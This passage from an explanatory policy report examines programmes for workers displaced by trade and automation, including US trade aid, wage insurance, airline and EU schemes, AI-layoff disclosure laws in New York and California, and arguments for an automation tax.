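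Hyman's estimate is the better guide to whether training paid off, but it has limits. It measures the effect on workers whose petitions a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would refuse, and the effect may differ for workers with obvious cases. It also misses any extra layoffs by employers who knew the government would support the workers they dismissed.

Neither study found that aid restored what workers had lost. If the claims handler suffered the same 25 percent loss as Pennsylvania's long-serving workers, the loss would total $150,000 over ten years. A $50,000 gain from aid would make up a third of that, and the gain would end after those ten years.

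### Paying people to take a lower-paid job

Unlike aid for training, wage insurance pays workers only once they have a new job. A claims handler offered a job at $45,000 would in effect be choosing one at $52,500, with the insurance making up the difference. This should make people look harder and turn down fewer offers, but they may take poor jobs and still be in them when the payments stop.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the program's age limit to test wage insurance. A worker laid off at 50 could claim it, while an otherwise similar worker laid off at 49 normally could not. The study covers 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms that had petitioned for aid.

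Disability insurance rules also become easier to meet at 50, which draws some people out of work and complicates the comparison. To remove that effect, the researchers measured the same jump at 50 among workers whose petitions the Labor Department had refused. These workers could not get wage insurance at any age, so any change among them at 50 had to come from something else, and the researchers subtracted it.

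Over the two years after the layoff, eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points. Over four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned an average of $68,630. Nearly all of the gain came from returning to work about a quarter of a year sooner. The study found no sign that people settled for lower wages, or that they moved to better industries as some supporters had hoped. The effect on employment was gone after four years.

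The researchers calculate that the programme paid for itself through extra taxes and lower spending on unemployment benefits. As a rough check, an extra $18,000 in earnings, taxed at 20 percent, brings in $3,600. If 30 percent of eligible workers draw the full $10,000, the payments cost $3,000 per eligible worker. The government also saves on unemployment benefits.

*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) followed 2,030 Virginia workers displaced between the ages of 45 and 54. Among those aged 50 to 54, 30 percent received wage insurance, compared with 5 percent of the younger group, most of whom went into training instead. The older group was more likely to have a job for the first three years. After that, the two groups had similar employment, and the older workers earned the same or slightly less relative to their old pay. Wage insurance may therefore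 do about as much for long-run earnings as training, with less time out of work.

These results describe people around 50 at a time when few workers had wage insurance. If all displaced workers had it, some might take jobs that others would have found, and the gain to the whole economy would be smaller. A 30-year-old might also lose more than a 50-year-old by taking the first job offered instead of training for a new occupation. The 2024 study cannot show whether either effect would occur.

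Eligibility rules also affect how many workers wage insurance reaches. Canada tested a more generous version in five cities, paying 75 percent of the gap between a worker's old and new wages for two years, but only to people who found full-time work within 26 weeks. Few qualified, and the effects were modest. In the American programme, more than 40 percent of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. Germany required people to apply before starting the new job, and few did.

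### How small the programme was beside the losses

Imports from China grew very quickly after 2000. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from these imports eliminated between 2 million and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses. In 2017 Congress provided $790 million for the programme that aids workers displaced by trade, its largest budget of the following decade. If 2 million people each lost $10,000 a year, that budget would cover about 4 percent of their $20 billion in losses. This overstates the number of displaced people, since some of the jobs disappeared through reduced hiring, but the budget would fall far short after any reasonable correction.

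Most workers hurt by Chinese competition got help from programs other than trade adjustment assistance, or got no help. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas more and less exposed to that competition. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, government payments to individuals rose by about $58 per resident. Trade adjustment assistance accounted for about 23 cents of that, and disability insurance for more than $8. Disability insurance generally pays people only as long as they do little or no work, so the country spent far more on helping workers leave the labour market than on helping them find new jobs.

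The programme's main failing was that it reached so few displaced workers. Those it did reach received substantial aid, averaging about $13,000 in training and $23,000 in income support, according to the Labor Department.

### Automation's own programme, redirected

Seven months before he signed the trade law, Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act of March 1962. Its supporters expected automation to put large numbers of experienced workers out of work. The Act paid for training courses and living allowances, chiefly for unemployed people with several years' experience who supported a family.

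The economy then recovered, and employers rehired many of those workers. The people still looking for work were often young, poorly educated or Black, and had never held a steady job. Congress opened more places to young people in 1963. In 1966 the Labor Department planned to reserve about two-thirds of the programme for disadvantaged people, and in 1973 Congress replaced the Act with a general programme for the unemployed. These changes sent the money to people who needed it more, but left no federal programme specifically for workers displaced by machines.

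For those who did train, the economist Orley Ashenfelter estimated gains of $150 to $500 a year for men, falling to perhaps half that after five years, and $300 to $600 for women, with no sign of a decline. These figures are rough, because estimates of this kind change a good deal with the choice of comparison group, as Ashenfelter and David Card later showed. Forty years later, Hyman found a fading gain similar to the one among men.

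In 1964 Congress also set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included Walter Reuther of the car workers' union, Thomas Watson of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. Their report, in February 1966, concluded that unemployment had been high because people and firms were spending too little, and that machines mainly affected who lost their jobs. On this view an aid programme limited to victims of automation made little sense. The commission instead proposed help for anyone in difficulty:

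- public jobs for people who could not find other work, starting with about 500,000;
- a minimum income for every family;
- two free years of education after high school;
- a national computer system to match workers with vacancies, and help with moving costs.

By the time the report came out, unemployment was below 4 percent and President Johnson was spending heavily on the war in Vietnam. The minimum income and the guarantee of a public job never became law. President Nixon's plan for a family income floor passed the House twice but failed in the Senate. In the 1970s Congress paid for temporary public jobs, and states set up computerised job banks, but neither was the permanent system the commission had wanted.

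A president who wanted lower tariffs needed approval from Congress, so unions could demand something in return for their support. Firms need no such approval to adopt new technology, as AT&T did with dial telephones and insurers do with software. Workers displaced by machines were numerous but had no similar chance to bargain, which helps explain why trade aid lasted sixty years while the automation programme lost its purpose in about four.

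### The promise to airline workers

Congress made a more specific promise in 1978, when it ended federal control over airline fares and routes. Unions feared that competition would bankrupt some airlines and push others to cut staff. The Airline Deregulation Act therefore included an Employee Protection Program for workers with at least four years at an airline when the law took effect.

Protected airline workers were to receive monthly payments from the government for up to six years if deregulation was the main reason their airline went bankrupt or cut at least 7.5 percent of its full-time staff within a year. Those laid off within ten years would also have the first right to be hired in their occupation by any other established airline that was recruiting.

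Nobody ever received a monthly payment, because the law made payments depend on money that Congress had to provide separately each year, and Congress never provided any. When the airline Braniff stopped flying in May 1982, some 9,000 people lost their jobs and got nothing from the programme. Proving that deregulation was the main cause of the job losses would have been difficult anyway, because the early 1980s also brought high fuel prices and a recession.

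The hiring right cost the government nothing and lasted longer. The Labor Department took years to write rules for it, and airlines challenged it in court. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1987, about a year and a half before the ten-year period ended. Congress repealed the whole programme in 1998.

The railway workers' protections, also a response to federal policy, had survived because the railways paid for them and the regulator could refuse a merger. The airline workers had a statutory promise, but no employer was bound to pay for it and it had no budget.

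### Europe's globalisation fund

The European Union set up the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2007, partly to show that it would look after people hurt by the open trade it promoted. The fund pays for displaced workers' training, career advice, help with starting a business and temporary allowances. Only national governments can apply, and they must pay part of the cost. The money may add to, but not replace, what employers owe their workers under national law or collective agreements, such as severance pay and social plans.

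At first a government had to show that changes in world trade had caused at least 1,000 redundancies. The EU lowered the threshold to 500 in 2009 and added job losses caused by the financial crisis. Since 2021 governments have been able to apply after any major restructuring, and the rules list automation and the move away from fossil fuels among the possible causes. The usual threshold is now 200 workers within four months. The 100 claims handlers whom the insurer replaced with software would be too few, but 200 would qualify on the same terms as 200 workers whose factory had moved to Asia.

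A government no longer has to prove that technology caused the job losses, which was the difficulty that made the coal and steel treaty's technology clause nearly useless. Grants have been slow, however, because each one needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments. In 2013 the European Court of Auditors found that approval had taken an average of 41 weeks, and that about a third of the money had gone on income support that governments would have paid anyway.

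The fund is also small. By the mid-2020s it had committed roughly €700 million for about 170,000 workers, or a little over €4,000 each. In 2024 the EU cut the fund's annual limit from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices, because the fund had rarely used the full amount. The limit is about €35 million in 2026 prices, enough for some 8,500 people across 27 countries at the average grant.

In April 2025 the European Commission proposed letting the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund help workers who face dismissal in a restructuring before they lose their jobs. Car makers and their suppliers were cutting staff, and the Commission wanted people to start training while still employed. The Swedish evidence on advance notice supports that timing, but the fund's annual limit would still allow it to reach only a few thousand workers a year.

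## How a programme decides what caused a job loss

The European fund no longer requires governments to prove what caused job losses. Most older schemes covered losses from only one cause, so someone had to decide why each job was lost. The wording of the eligibility test could matter more than the size of the benefit. American trade aid reached almost nobody in the 1960s because its original test was so strict.

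### Four tests side by side

The narrowest test is in the 1936 agreement between the railways and their unions. As Griffin quotes it, the agreement covered changes in employment "solely due to and resulting from such coordination", meaning a merger or a sharing of facilities, and excluded changes "brought about solely by other causes". Neither phrase covers a job lost partly because of a merger and partly because of falling traffic.

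The Pacific longshore agreement of 1960 measured hours instead of jobs. The text published by the Pacific Maritime Association excluded "a drop in tonnage due to a decline in economic activity" from the wage guarantee. The two sides left the details of eligibility to later talks.

The coal and steel treaty's technology clause required an exceptionally large fall in the need for labour. American trade aid, after Congress relaxed its rules in 1974, required only that imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The Trade Act defines this as an important cause, but not necessarily a more important one than any other.

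| Test | Cause that counts | How much of the loss it must explain | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway agreement, 1936 | A merger or pooling by two or more railways | All of it | The railways and unions, then an arbitrator |
| Longshore guarantee, 1960 | New working methods | The hours that the new methods removed | The employers and union, then an arbitrator |
| Coal and steel treaty, 1951 | New processes or equipment | Enough to make the fall in labour needs exceptionally large | The High Authority, if a government applies |
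| Trade aid, from 1974 | Imports, or a move of production abroad | An important part | The Labor Department |

### One firm with two causes

Suppose an insurer employs 300 claims handlers, who each settle 20 claims a week, or 6,000 in all. In one quarter, it loses a fifth of its customers to a rival and buys software that lets each handler settle 25 claims a week. With claims down to 4,800 a week, it needs 4,800 ÷ 25 = 192 handlers, so it dismisses 108.

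If the insurer had lost the customers but not bought the software, it would have needed 4,800 ÷ 20 = 240 handlers and dismissed 60. It actually dismissed 108, so the software added 48 dismissals. If it had instead bought the software and kept its customers, it would have needed 6,000 ÷ 25 = 240 handlers and also dismissed 60, so by this count the software caused 60 dismissals. The two counts differ by 12 because either event alone would have removed those 12 jobs.

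The answer could change again depending on why the insurer bought the software and why it lost customers. If it bought the software only because falling income forced it to save money, the lost customers caused all 108 dismissals. If the rival won those customers because its own software let it charge less, technology caused all 108, though some of it belonged to another company.

The four tests give very different results for these handlers:

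- **Railway agreement:** Nobody qualifies, because the insurer acted alone. If it had saved the same labour by merging its claims office with another insurer's, each handler would have had to show that the merger alone cost the job. The insurer could always answer that this particular handler was one of those it would have dismissed anyway.
- **Longshore guarantee:** The fund would make up the hours lost to the software, which is the work of either 48 or 60 people. The agreement had no rule for choosing between the two figures. It also had no clear answer for the lost customers, because losing business to a rival is not a decline in economic activity.
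- **Coal and steel treaty:** A government would struggle to show that 108 jobs were an exceptionally large loss, especially in a city with other office employers. It would do better to apply under the clause for changes in the market.
- **Trade aid:** If the rival was foreign, the Labor Department could have certified the whole group, including the people who lost their jobs to the software. If the rival was American, nobody would have qualified.

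Even a lenient test depends on the judgment of the person applying it, as the differences between lenient and strict investigators of trade aid showed. Those investigators could at least compare a firm's sales with import statistics and ask its customers where they now bought. By contrast, no public statistics show how many claims a handler settles with and without a piece of software. Firms hold that evidence, and so far governments have mostly had to rely on what employers report.

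### New York's checkbox

New York was the first state to ask employers about AI when they announce mass layoffs. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the question in January 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) reports that it appeared that March as a checkbox on the advance notice form. Employers check the box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology.

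By May 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had marked the box for technology-related job losses, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They gave reasons such as economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy or relocation. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported on 3 December that still no notice had cited AI.

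All 160 companies may have been truthful in leaving the box blank if AI rarely causes mass layoffs. If 1 percent of them had cut jobs partly because of AI and all answered truthfully, the chance that none marked the box would be about one in five (0.99 to the power of 160). At 5 percent, the chance falls to about one in 3,700. Fortune's *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs* (2025) reports that the share linking layoffs to AI is 31 percent among technology, media and communications companies, compared with 11 percent overall. If 11 percent also held for the New York companies, about 18 of them should have marked the box. They may be less exposed to AI than the companies in the survey, but some probably left the box blank when AI played a part.

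Hochul's administration added a checkbox about automation to New York's layoff notice form, but the legislature did not change the notice law, so an employer can leave the box blank without clearly breaking a rule. It can argue that the question is not compulsory, that its software does not count as "automation", or that a contributing cause is not enough. The lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025) call the checkbox mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, thinks the checkbox will achieve little without clear guidance on what counts and whether answering is mandatory.

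The form does not cover small layoffs. In New York, a mass layoff must generally eliminate at least 25 full-time jobs that make up at least a third of those at the site, or 250 jobs. The insurer's 108 dismissals out of 300 would require a notice. Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx would not have had to file one for the 12 nurses it laid off in 2026. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) describes their union's claim that the jobs went to an AI system.

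### Laws and bills that would ask more

New York's legislature passed a broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act, in June 2026. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees, and publicly traded companies of any size, to report to the state by 1 March each year. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), they would have to estimate how many workers they displaced or hired, and how many had their hours raised or cut, "in whole or in part" because of AI. They would also have to report positions left unfilled because of AI. Businesses that fail to report could pay up to $500 a day.

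Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill. In late August its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, was still urging her to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). If Hochul signs, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on 30 September 2026. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that employers must disclose more in layoff notices when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The state must also publish a quarterly summary of the job losses that employers attribute to technology. The 60-day notice period, the penalties and the thresholds for giving notice stay the same.

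Other states word the causal link differently. New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Transparency Act* (2026), a separate bill, covers technology that has "replaced or materially altered" the workers' duties and would require employers to estimate the share of positions affected. Another New York bill would also require employers to name the AI system's supplier. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* describes similar proposals in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Minnesota.

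| Measure | When a loss counts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York notice question | Technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs | In use since March 2025 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | The employer's use of AI caused the loss, in whole or in part | Passed in June 2026, with a decision by the governor due by the end of the year |
| New York AI Workforce Impact Transparency Act | AI, automation or a machine-based process caused the loss in whole or in part, and replaced or materially changed the work | Introduced and sent to committee in January 2026 |
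| New York automation displacement protection act | AI or automation was the whole cause, or a substantial part of it, and removed positions or at least 25 percent of total working time within a year | Introduced in 2026 |
| California SB 951 | AI or other automated technology caused the layoff, relocation or termination | Signed, in force from July 2027 |
| Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act | The cuts are connected to AI or another technological change | In force since October 2026 |
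| New Jersey AI Workforce Transition Act | The employer lays off 25 or more people because of AI | Proposed |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | The layoff is substantially due to AI replacing or automating the work | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 |

The federal bill has sponsors from both parties in both chambers. Companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results.

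Under these definitions, the insurer could report different numbers for the same 108 dismissals. It could report 48, the number of jobs it would have kept without the software, or 60, the number it would have cut because of the software alone. If it treated the layoff as one decision with two causes, all 108 would count under "in whole or in part". If thousands of employers each choose their own method, the total will be hard to interpret.

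Critics of the AI Labor Information Act make a similar point. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them, so employers cannot say when AI contributed to a cut except in clear cases, such as chatbots taking over customer support. He favours putting more effort into retraining. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, expects the figures to mislead lawmakers and suggests that the state get data on AI use from the AI companies.

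Their objection is strong against a single total but weaker against the individual reports. Officials could learn a lot from an insurer that reported which tasks it had given to software and how many people used to do them, and that information is easier to check than an opinion about cause.

### Who wants which answer

Employers that leave the New York box blank often give investors the impression that technology did reduce their workforce. In June 2026 the software company Oracle reported that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year, and it disclosed in its annual filing that adopting AI had reduced the number of staff. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, told shareholders that AI was the reason for cutting its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000.

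Shareholders may see job cuts attributed to AI as a sign of efficiency and cuts attributed to lost customers as a sign of weakness. State officials, unions and newspapers may treat the AI explanation as a reason to demand retraining, bargaining or a tax. An employer that has both lost customers and bought software can truthfully emphasise either cause.

Counts that rely on employers' announcements therefore probably include some exaggeration. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 announced job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts. The count for the same period of 2025 was 54,694. The firm's Andy Challenger noted that AI had returned as a reason in November after three quiet months. Companies kept using AI during those months, so some of the swing may come from how they chose to explain their cuts.

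In Gallup polling from June 2026, only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason. Gallup cautioned that this may miss indirect effects, since AI can make a wider reorganisation possible without anyone calling it an AI layoff. Workers may also never learn the real reason. The 1 percent and the 21 percent could both be accurate, because a main reason is a stricter test than a reason an employer mentions.

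These incentives depend mostly on who pays. Under trade aid, blaming imports cost the employer nothing, so the firm and its workers wanted the same answer and only the investigator had a reason to doubt it. A charge on AI layoffs would give them opposing interests. Mississippi legislators considered a tax of up to $10,000 for each job that AI displaced. The insurer would owe up to $480,000 on 48 jobs or $1.08 million on 108, so as much as $600,000 would depend on the definition. New Jersey's bill would give people displaced by AI 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefit, so every dismissed worker in the state would have a reason to blame AI. Employers would have a reason to deny it, because the bill would also require 90 days' notice of AI layoffs, with penalties of up to $3,000 per worker.

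Court rulings can also discourage employers from naming technology as the cause of a dismissal. The Beijing company that dismissed Liu cited AI as its legal ground and lost, so another Beijing employer with both new software and falling orders has good reason to cite only the falling orders.

### Jobs that nobody advertised

If the insurer waited three years and let 108 handlers resign or retire without replacing them, it would dismiss no one and file no notice. All four older tests start with a person who has lost work, whether a railway employee, a registered longshoreman, a redundant miner or a worker in a certified group. Someone who would have applied for a handler's job in the third year has no employer, no length of service and no record of a loss.

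Under the AI Labor Information Act, employers would report positions they had left unfilled because of AI. Senator Hinchey warns that AI could remove the early and middle stages of careers across the economy. But employers would have to estimate how many people they would have hired without AI. A new insurer that opened with software and 192 handlers would report no unfilled positions, although it might have needed 240 handlers without the software. A government could use the figures to see that young people need help, but not to identify whom to pay.

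### Paying whatever the cause

A programme can avoid deciding what caused a job loss by covering every job that disappears, as British redundancy law, New Jersey's severance law and Sweden's job security councils do. An official then has to establish only whether the employer still needs the work done and how long the person worked there. Payroll records are usually enough to establish both. All 108 of the insurer's handlers would qualify if they had worked there long enough, and neither the insurer nor the handlers would gain by blaming the software.

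Helping displaced workers whatever the cause of their job loss costs much more than helping only those displaced by AI. The official count of displaced American workers is about 2.5 million a year. If each received the roughly $36,000 per person that trade aid spent on training and income support, the total would be about $89 billion a year. Covering only the 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI would cost about $5 billion. The comparison is rough, because announced cuts are not the same as people who lose their jobs and many workers would not take up the aid, but covering every cause would still cost many times as much.

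With a fixed budget, covering more workers means a smaller benefit for each. The $790 million that Congress provided for trade aid in 2017 would give each of the 2.5 million displaced workers about $320. If it went only to the workers counted in the AI cuts, each would get about $5,500.

General programmes also spend money on people who would have managed without it, probably including some of those helped by Sweden's councils. A programme can narrow the group using facts that nobody has much reason to dispute, such as length of service or whether the person is still out of work after some months. Limiting aid to people who had held their jobs for at least three years would cut the $89 billion to about $40 billion and direct it to the workers whose losses researchers have measured most thoroughly. But it would leave out recent recruits, who may work in the entry-level jobs most exposed to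 AI.

A programme that ignores why workers lost their jobs also leaves the government without a record of how many jobs AI has removed. The government could still collect that information through separate surveys that keep employers' names confidential. New York doesn't charge employers for marking the box, but it publishes their notices under their names, which may be enough to deter them from marking it.

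## Arguments over whether the firm or the public should pay

A programme that covers job losses from any cause still needs someone to pay. People have offered four main reasons why the worker should not: those who gain from a change should compensate those it harms; a firm should pay for costs it would otherwise ignore; long service gives a worker a claim on the employer; and everyone should share the risk because nobody can tell whose job will go next. All four reasons can apply to the same dismissal and still lead to different payers.

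### Sharing the gains

The gain-sharing argument has three premises:

1. A change that cuts jobs makes some people better off and others worse off.
2. The workers who lose have done nothing wrong, and the others could not have gained without cutting their jobs.
3. People who gain at others' expense should make good the losses, at least up to the size of the gain.

Suppose an insurer replaces a claims handler earning $60,000 with software that costs $30,000 a year, and the handler finds other work at $45,000. The insurer gains $30,000 a year and the handler loses $15,000, so the insurer could cover the whole loss and keep half its gain. If the software costs $50,000, the insurer gains only $10,000, which is too little to cover the handler's loss.

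In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), the economist John Stuart Mill gave an example of how an employer can gain from an improvement that harms his workers. A farmer spends 2,000 measures of corn a year on labourers and harvests 2,400, a profit of 400. He then uses half his capital to improve the land, after which he needs only half the labourers. If the land now yields 1,500, he recovers the 1,000 he pays them and keeps 500. His profit has risen by a quarter, while his labourers' total pay has halved.

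Mill doubted that machines often harmed workers as a whole, because employers usually introduced machines gradually and paid for them out of new savings. But he thought machines nearly always put some particular group out of work, and that these people were "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity". Since the whole country gained, he thought legislators had the duty to look after these workers. He also thought legislators should slow the change if it ever came fast enough to shrink the funds that paid wages.

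Donald Richberg, a lawyer for the railway unions, told a Senate committee in 1933 that an industry's first obligation was to provide a living for those who had "invested their lives" in it. At the time, 800,000 of the 1.8 million workers his clients represented had no job. Griffin, who quotes the testimony, interprets the railway agreements that followed as requiring companies to share a little of their merger gains for a time. But Richberg also argued that if Congress made the railways combine their operations, the government would have to take responsibility for supporting the workers who lost their jobs.

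Mill and Richberg disagree partly because the gain from an improvement can pass from the firm to its customers. Mill noted that the benefit goes either to the owner in higher profits or to customers in lower prices. If every insurer buys the same software, competition will push premiums down, and after a few years the insurer that dismissed the handler may earn no more than before. A charge on that insurer would then fall on a firm that no longer has the gain.

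Supporters can answer that insurers would pass on the charge as well as the gain. If every insurer pays the same amount for each handler it replaces, premiums fall a little less, and customers help to compensate the handlers. This works only if no competitor escapes the charge and someone can measure the gain. In the Rock Island case, the regulator could estimate the gain because the companies needed approval for a particular lease, but nobody reviews an insurer's software purchases in that way. The gain-sharing argument therefore best supports a charge on the adopting firm for the first few years and help from taxpayers after that.

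### Costs that the firm ignores

The second argument is about waste and does not depend on fairness. Its premise is that cutting a job imposes costs on people outside the firm. The firm ignores those costs when deciding, so it cuts some jobs even though the total cost exceeds its saving. A charge equal to the ignored cost would prevent those cuts and allow the others.

For Blanchard and Tirole the ignored cost was the unemployment benefit. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas studied another cost, the money that displaced workers stop spending. Suppose ten identical firms share a town's custom equally. Each worker earns $60,000 and spends 80 percent of it with the ten firms, and software can do the same job for $50,000. A replaced worker recovers 75 percent of the old pay through a new job or benefits, so the firms' sales fall by

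0.8 × 0.25 × $60,000 = $12,000 a year.

A firm that replaces one worker saves $10,000 a year but bears only a tenth of the $12,000 in lost sales, or $1,200, so it comes out $8,800 ahead. If all ten firms replace one worker each, every firm saves $10,000 and loses $12,000 in sales. A firm that kept its worker while the other nine replaced theirs would do even worse, losing $10,800 in sales and saving nothing. Each firm therefore replaces its worker whatever it expects the others to do, and all ten end up $2,000 a year worse off. The workers are worse off too. A promise among the firms to keep their workers would not last, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

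In the general version, w is the wage, λ is the share of pay that workers spend with these firms, η is the share of lost pay that they recover, and N is the number of firms. Each automated job reduces spending at these firms by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. A firm automates if its saving is more than ℓ/N, but the firms as a group gain only if the saving is more than ℓ. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated job raises each firm's threshold to ℓ. In the town, the tax is $10,800, which turns each firm's $8,800 gain into a $2,000 loss. If the software cost only $30,000, a firm would still automate, gaining $18,000 after the tax. As in Blanchard and Tirole's scheme, the tax stops only the wasteful replacements.

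A basic income paid for out of general taxation would not reduce a firm's incentive to automate. If it raised every firm's sales by $5,000, a firm would collect the $5,000 whether or not it automated, and automating would still bring in $8,800 more than not automating. A tax on profits also fails, because it takes the same share of profit either way, so the more profitable choice stays the same. Severance pay and wage insurance help somewhat, because workers who receive them keep spending.

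Falk and Tsoukalas apply this conclusion only to basic income of that kind, and they accept that it would raise living standards. A country could also use an automation tax to fund a basic income. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, supports the tax but rejects their view of basic income. He would exempt firms that shared their gains, for example through a four-day week at full pay.

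### Does the spending really disappear?

The basic model assumes that the firms' owners spend none of their $10,000 saving in the town. Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption and find that owners would have to spend at least ℓ/s of the saving, s, there to remove the problem. In the example that is 120 percent, which is impossible.

But the firm also pays $50,000 to the software's maker, and the model leaves out any spending from that payment. If the maker's staff and shareholders spent a quarter of it with the same ten firms, the $12,500 would more than replace the lost $12,000. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a local economy in which no income disappears, but some goes to distant owners and AI suppliers who spend it elsewhere. The lost-spending argument is therefore stronger for a town, or for a country that imports its AI, than for the world.

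Banerjee and Wang also find that firms may be able to escape the trap. In their model, a firm that keeps its staff earns more from each extra customer, so keeping staff is profitable when enough other firms do the same and people in the town have money to spend. They recommend combining a charge on automation with temporary support to bring firms back to keeping their staff. This would not work if automating were the most profitable choice regardless of what other firms did.

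Total wages might not fall either. Tabarrok's *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) uses the most extreme scenario published by economists at Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. In that scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 60 percent to 45.2 percent by 2030, but the economy is 32.4 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Since 0.452 × 1.324 is about 0.60, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without it. Spending out of wages would then stay about the same, although the handler would still be worse off if the extra pay went to electricians.

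Lower prices are another reason to doubt a downward spiral. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to a forecast of such a spiral, points out that when supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure, which counts dollars, understates what people gain from cheaper goods.

In general, when someone loses only through a change in prices or wages, somebody else gains the same amount, so the loss is not waste. A rival that undercuts the insurer harms it without making the country poorer. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, explains that such effects can make an economy inefficient when markets are missing or borrowing is limited. Displaced workers face both problems, since they cannot buy insurance against their occupation disappearing and few banks would lend a former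 claims handler two years' living costs. In Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi's *Inefficient Automation* (2025), firms automate too much because workers move slowly between jobs and cannot borrow. These market failures are a firmer basis for the argument than lost spending, but better insurance for workers would then weaken the case for a tax.

The size of any tax depends heavily on how well displaced workers do afterwards. If they recovered all their pay, the right tax would be zero. If they ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little and should be subsidized. Workers displaced in the past lost a good deal, but whether future workers will is disputed. Fortune (2026) contrasts the venture capital firm a16z, which thinks predictions of an AI "job apocalypse" ignore economic history, with the economist Anton Korinek, who expects artificial general intelligence to break the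 pattern of the Industrial Revolution. Workers' skills may also erode as their own employer automates. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) includes this effect and arrives at the same tax if all firms are alike, but a larger total loss if some automate more than others.

In Bayraktar's full-economy model, households save and the gains go to whoever owns the machines. Consumption rises if AI raises productivity a lot and many people own a share of the gains, but falls if ownership is narrow and low-skilled workers find it harder to move up. His rough reading of American data puts the country near the boundary between these outcomes, and that result is too uncertain to justify a tax of $10,800 per job.

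### What long service earns

Richberg's phrase about people who had invested their lives in an industry also implies an argument about reliance. A worker who stays with one employer for twenty years learns its systems, buys a house nearby and passes up other jobs. These choices make sense only if the job lasts, and the employer encourages them because it wants experienced staff to stay. Neither side writes down what happens if the job ends, partly because neither can foresee which machines might end it. If an employer has led someone to rely on a job, the argument goes, it should bear part of the loss when it takes the job away.

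Steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, went to court after U.S. Steel announced in 1979 that it would close its mills there. The workers said that managers had promised to keep the mills open as long as they were profitable, and that they had changed how they worked in return. Judge Thomas Lambros suggested at an early hearing that the long relationship between the company and the town might have created a property right. He then ruled against the workers, and an appeals court agreed in 1980. The mills were not profitable, as the alleged promise required, and no existing law recognised such a property right.

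Employers can object that an adult who wants a guarantee should ask for one. On Lazear's view, workers who expect no severance pay will have obtained higher wages instead, so paying them on dismissal would compensate them twice. One reply is that some workers accept lower pay at first because they expect raises later, and an employer can dismiss them before the raises come. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988) that some of the profit from corporate takeovers came from new owners breaking such unwritten promises.

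The argument from reliance is good where pay rises with service faster than the worker's output, and much weaker where an employer pays the going rate and makes no promises. It supports a payment that grows with length of service, as British redundancy pay and the railway allowances do. It justifies almost nothing for a recent recruit, and nothing for a young person the firm never hired.

### Insuring everyone

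The insurance argument for public funding does not depend on showing that anyone did wrong or gained from the displacement. Raghuram Rajan writes in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026) that nobody knows how fast AI will displace workers, how far it will go or which sectors it will hit hardest. Workers cannot buy private insurance against that risk, and most would want some. A loss that would ruin one household costs each person very little when everyone shares it, so the largest possible pool, usually the whole country, should bear it.

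About 1.1 million longer-serving American workers lose their jobs each year. If each loses $15,000 of pay in the following year, replacing that pay would cost $16.5 billion, or roughly $100 for each of the country's approximately 160 million workers. If a firm of 1,000 dismissed 100 people and the remaining staff had to replace their lost pay, each would owe nearly $1,700. A pool limited to one occupation, such as claims handlers, would have the same problem, because the same software could displace all of its members at once.

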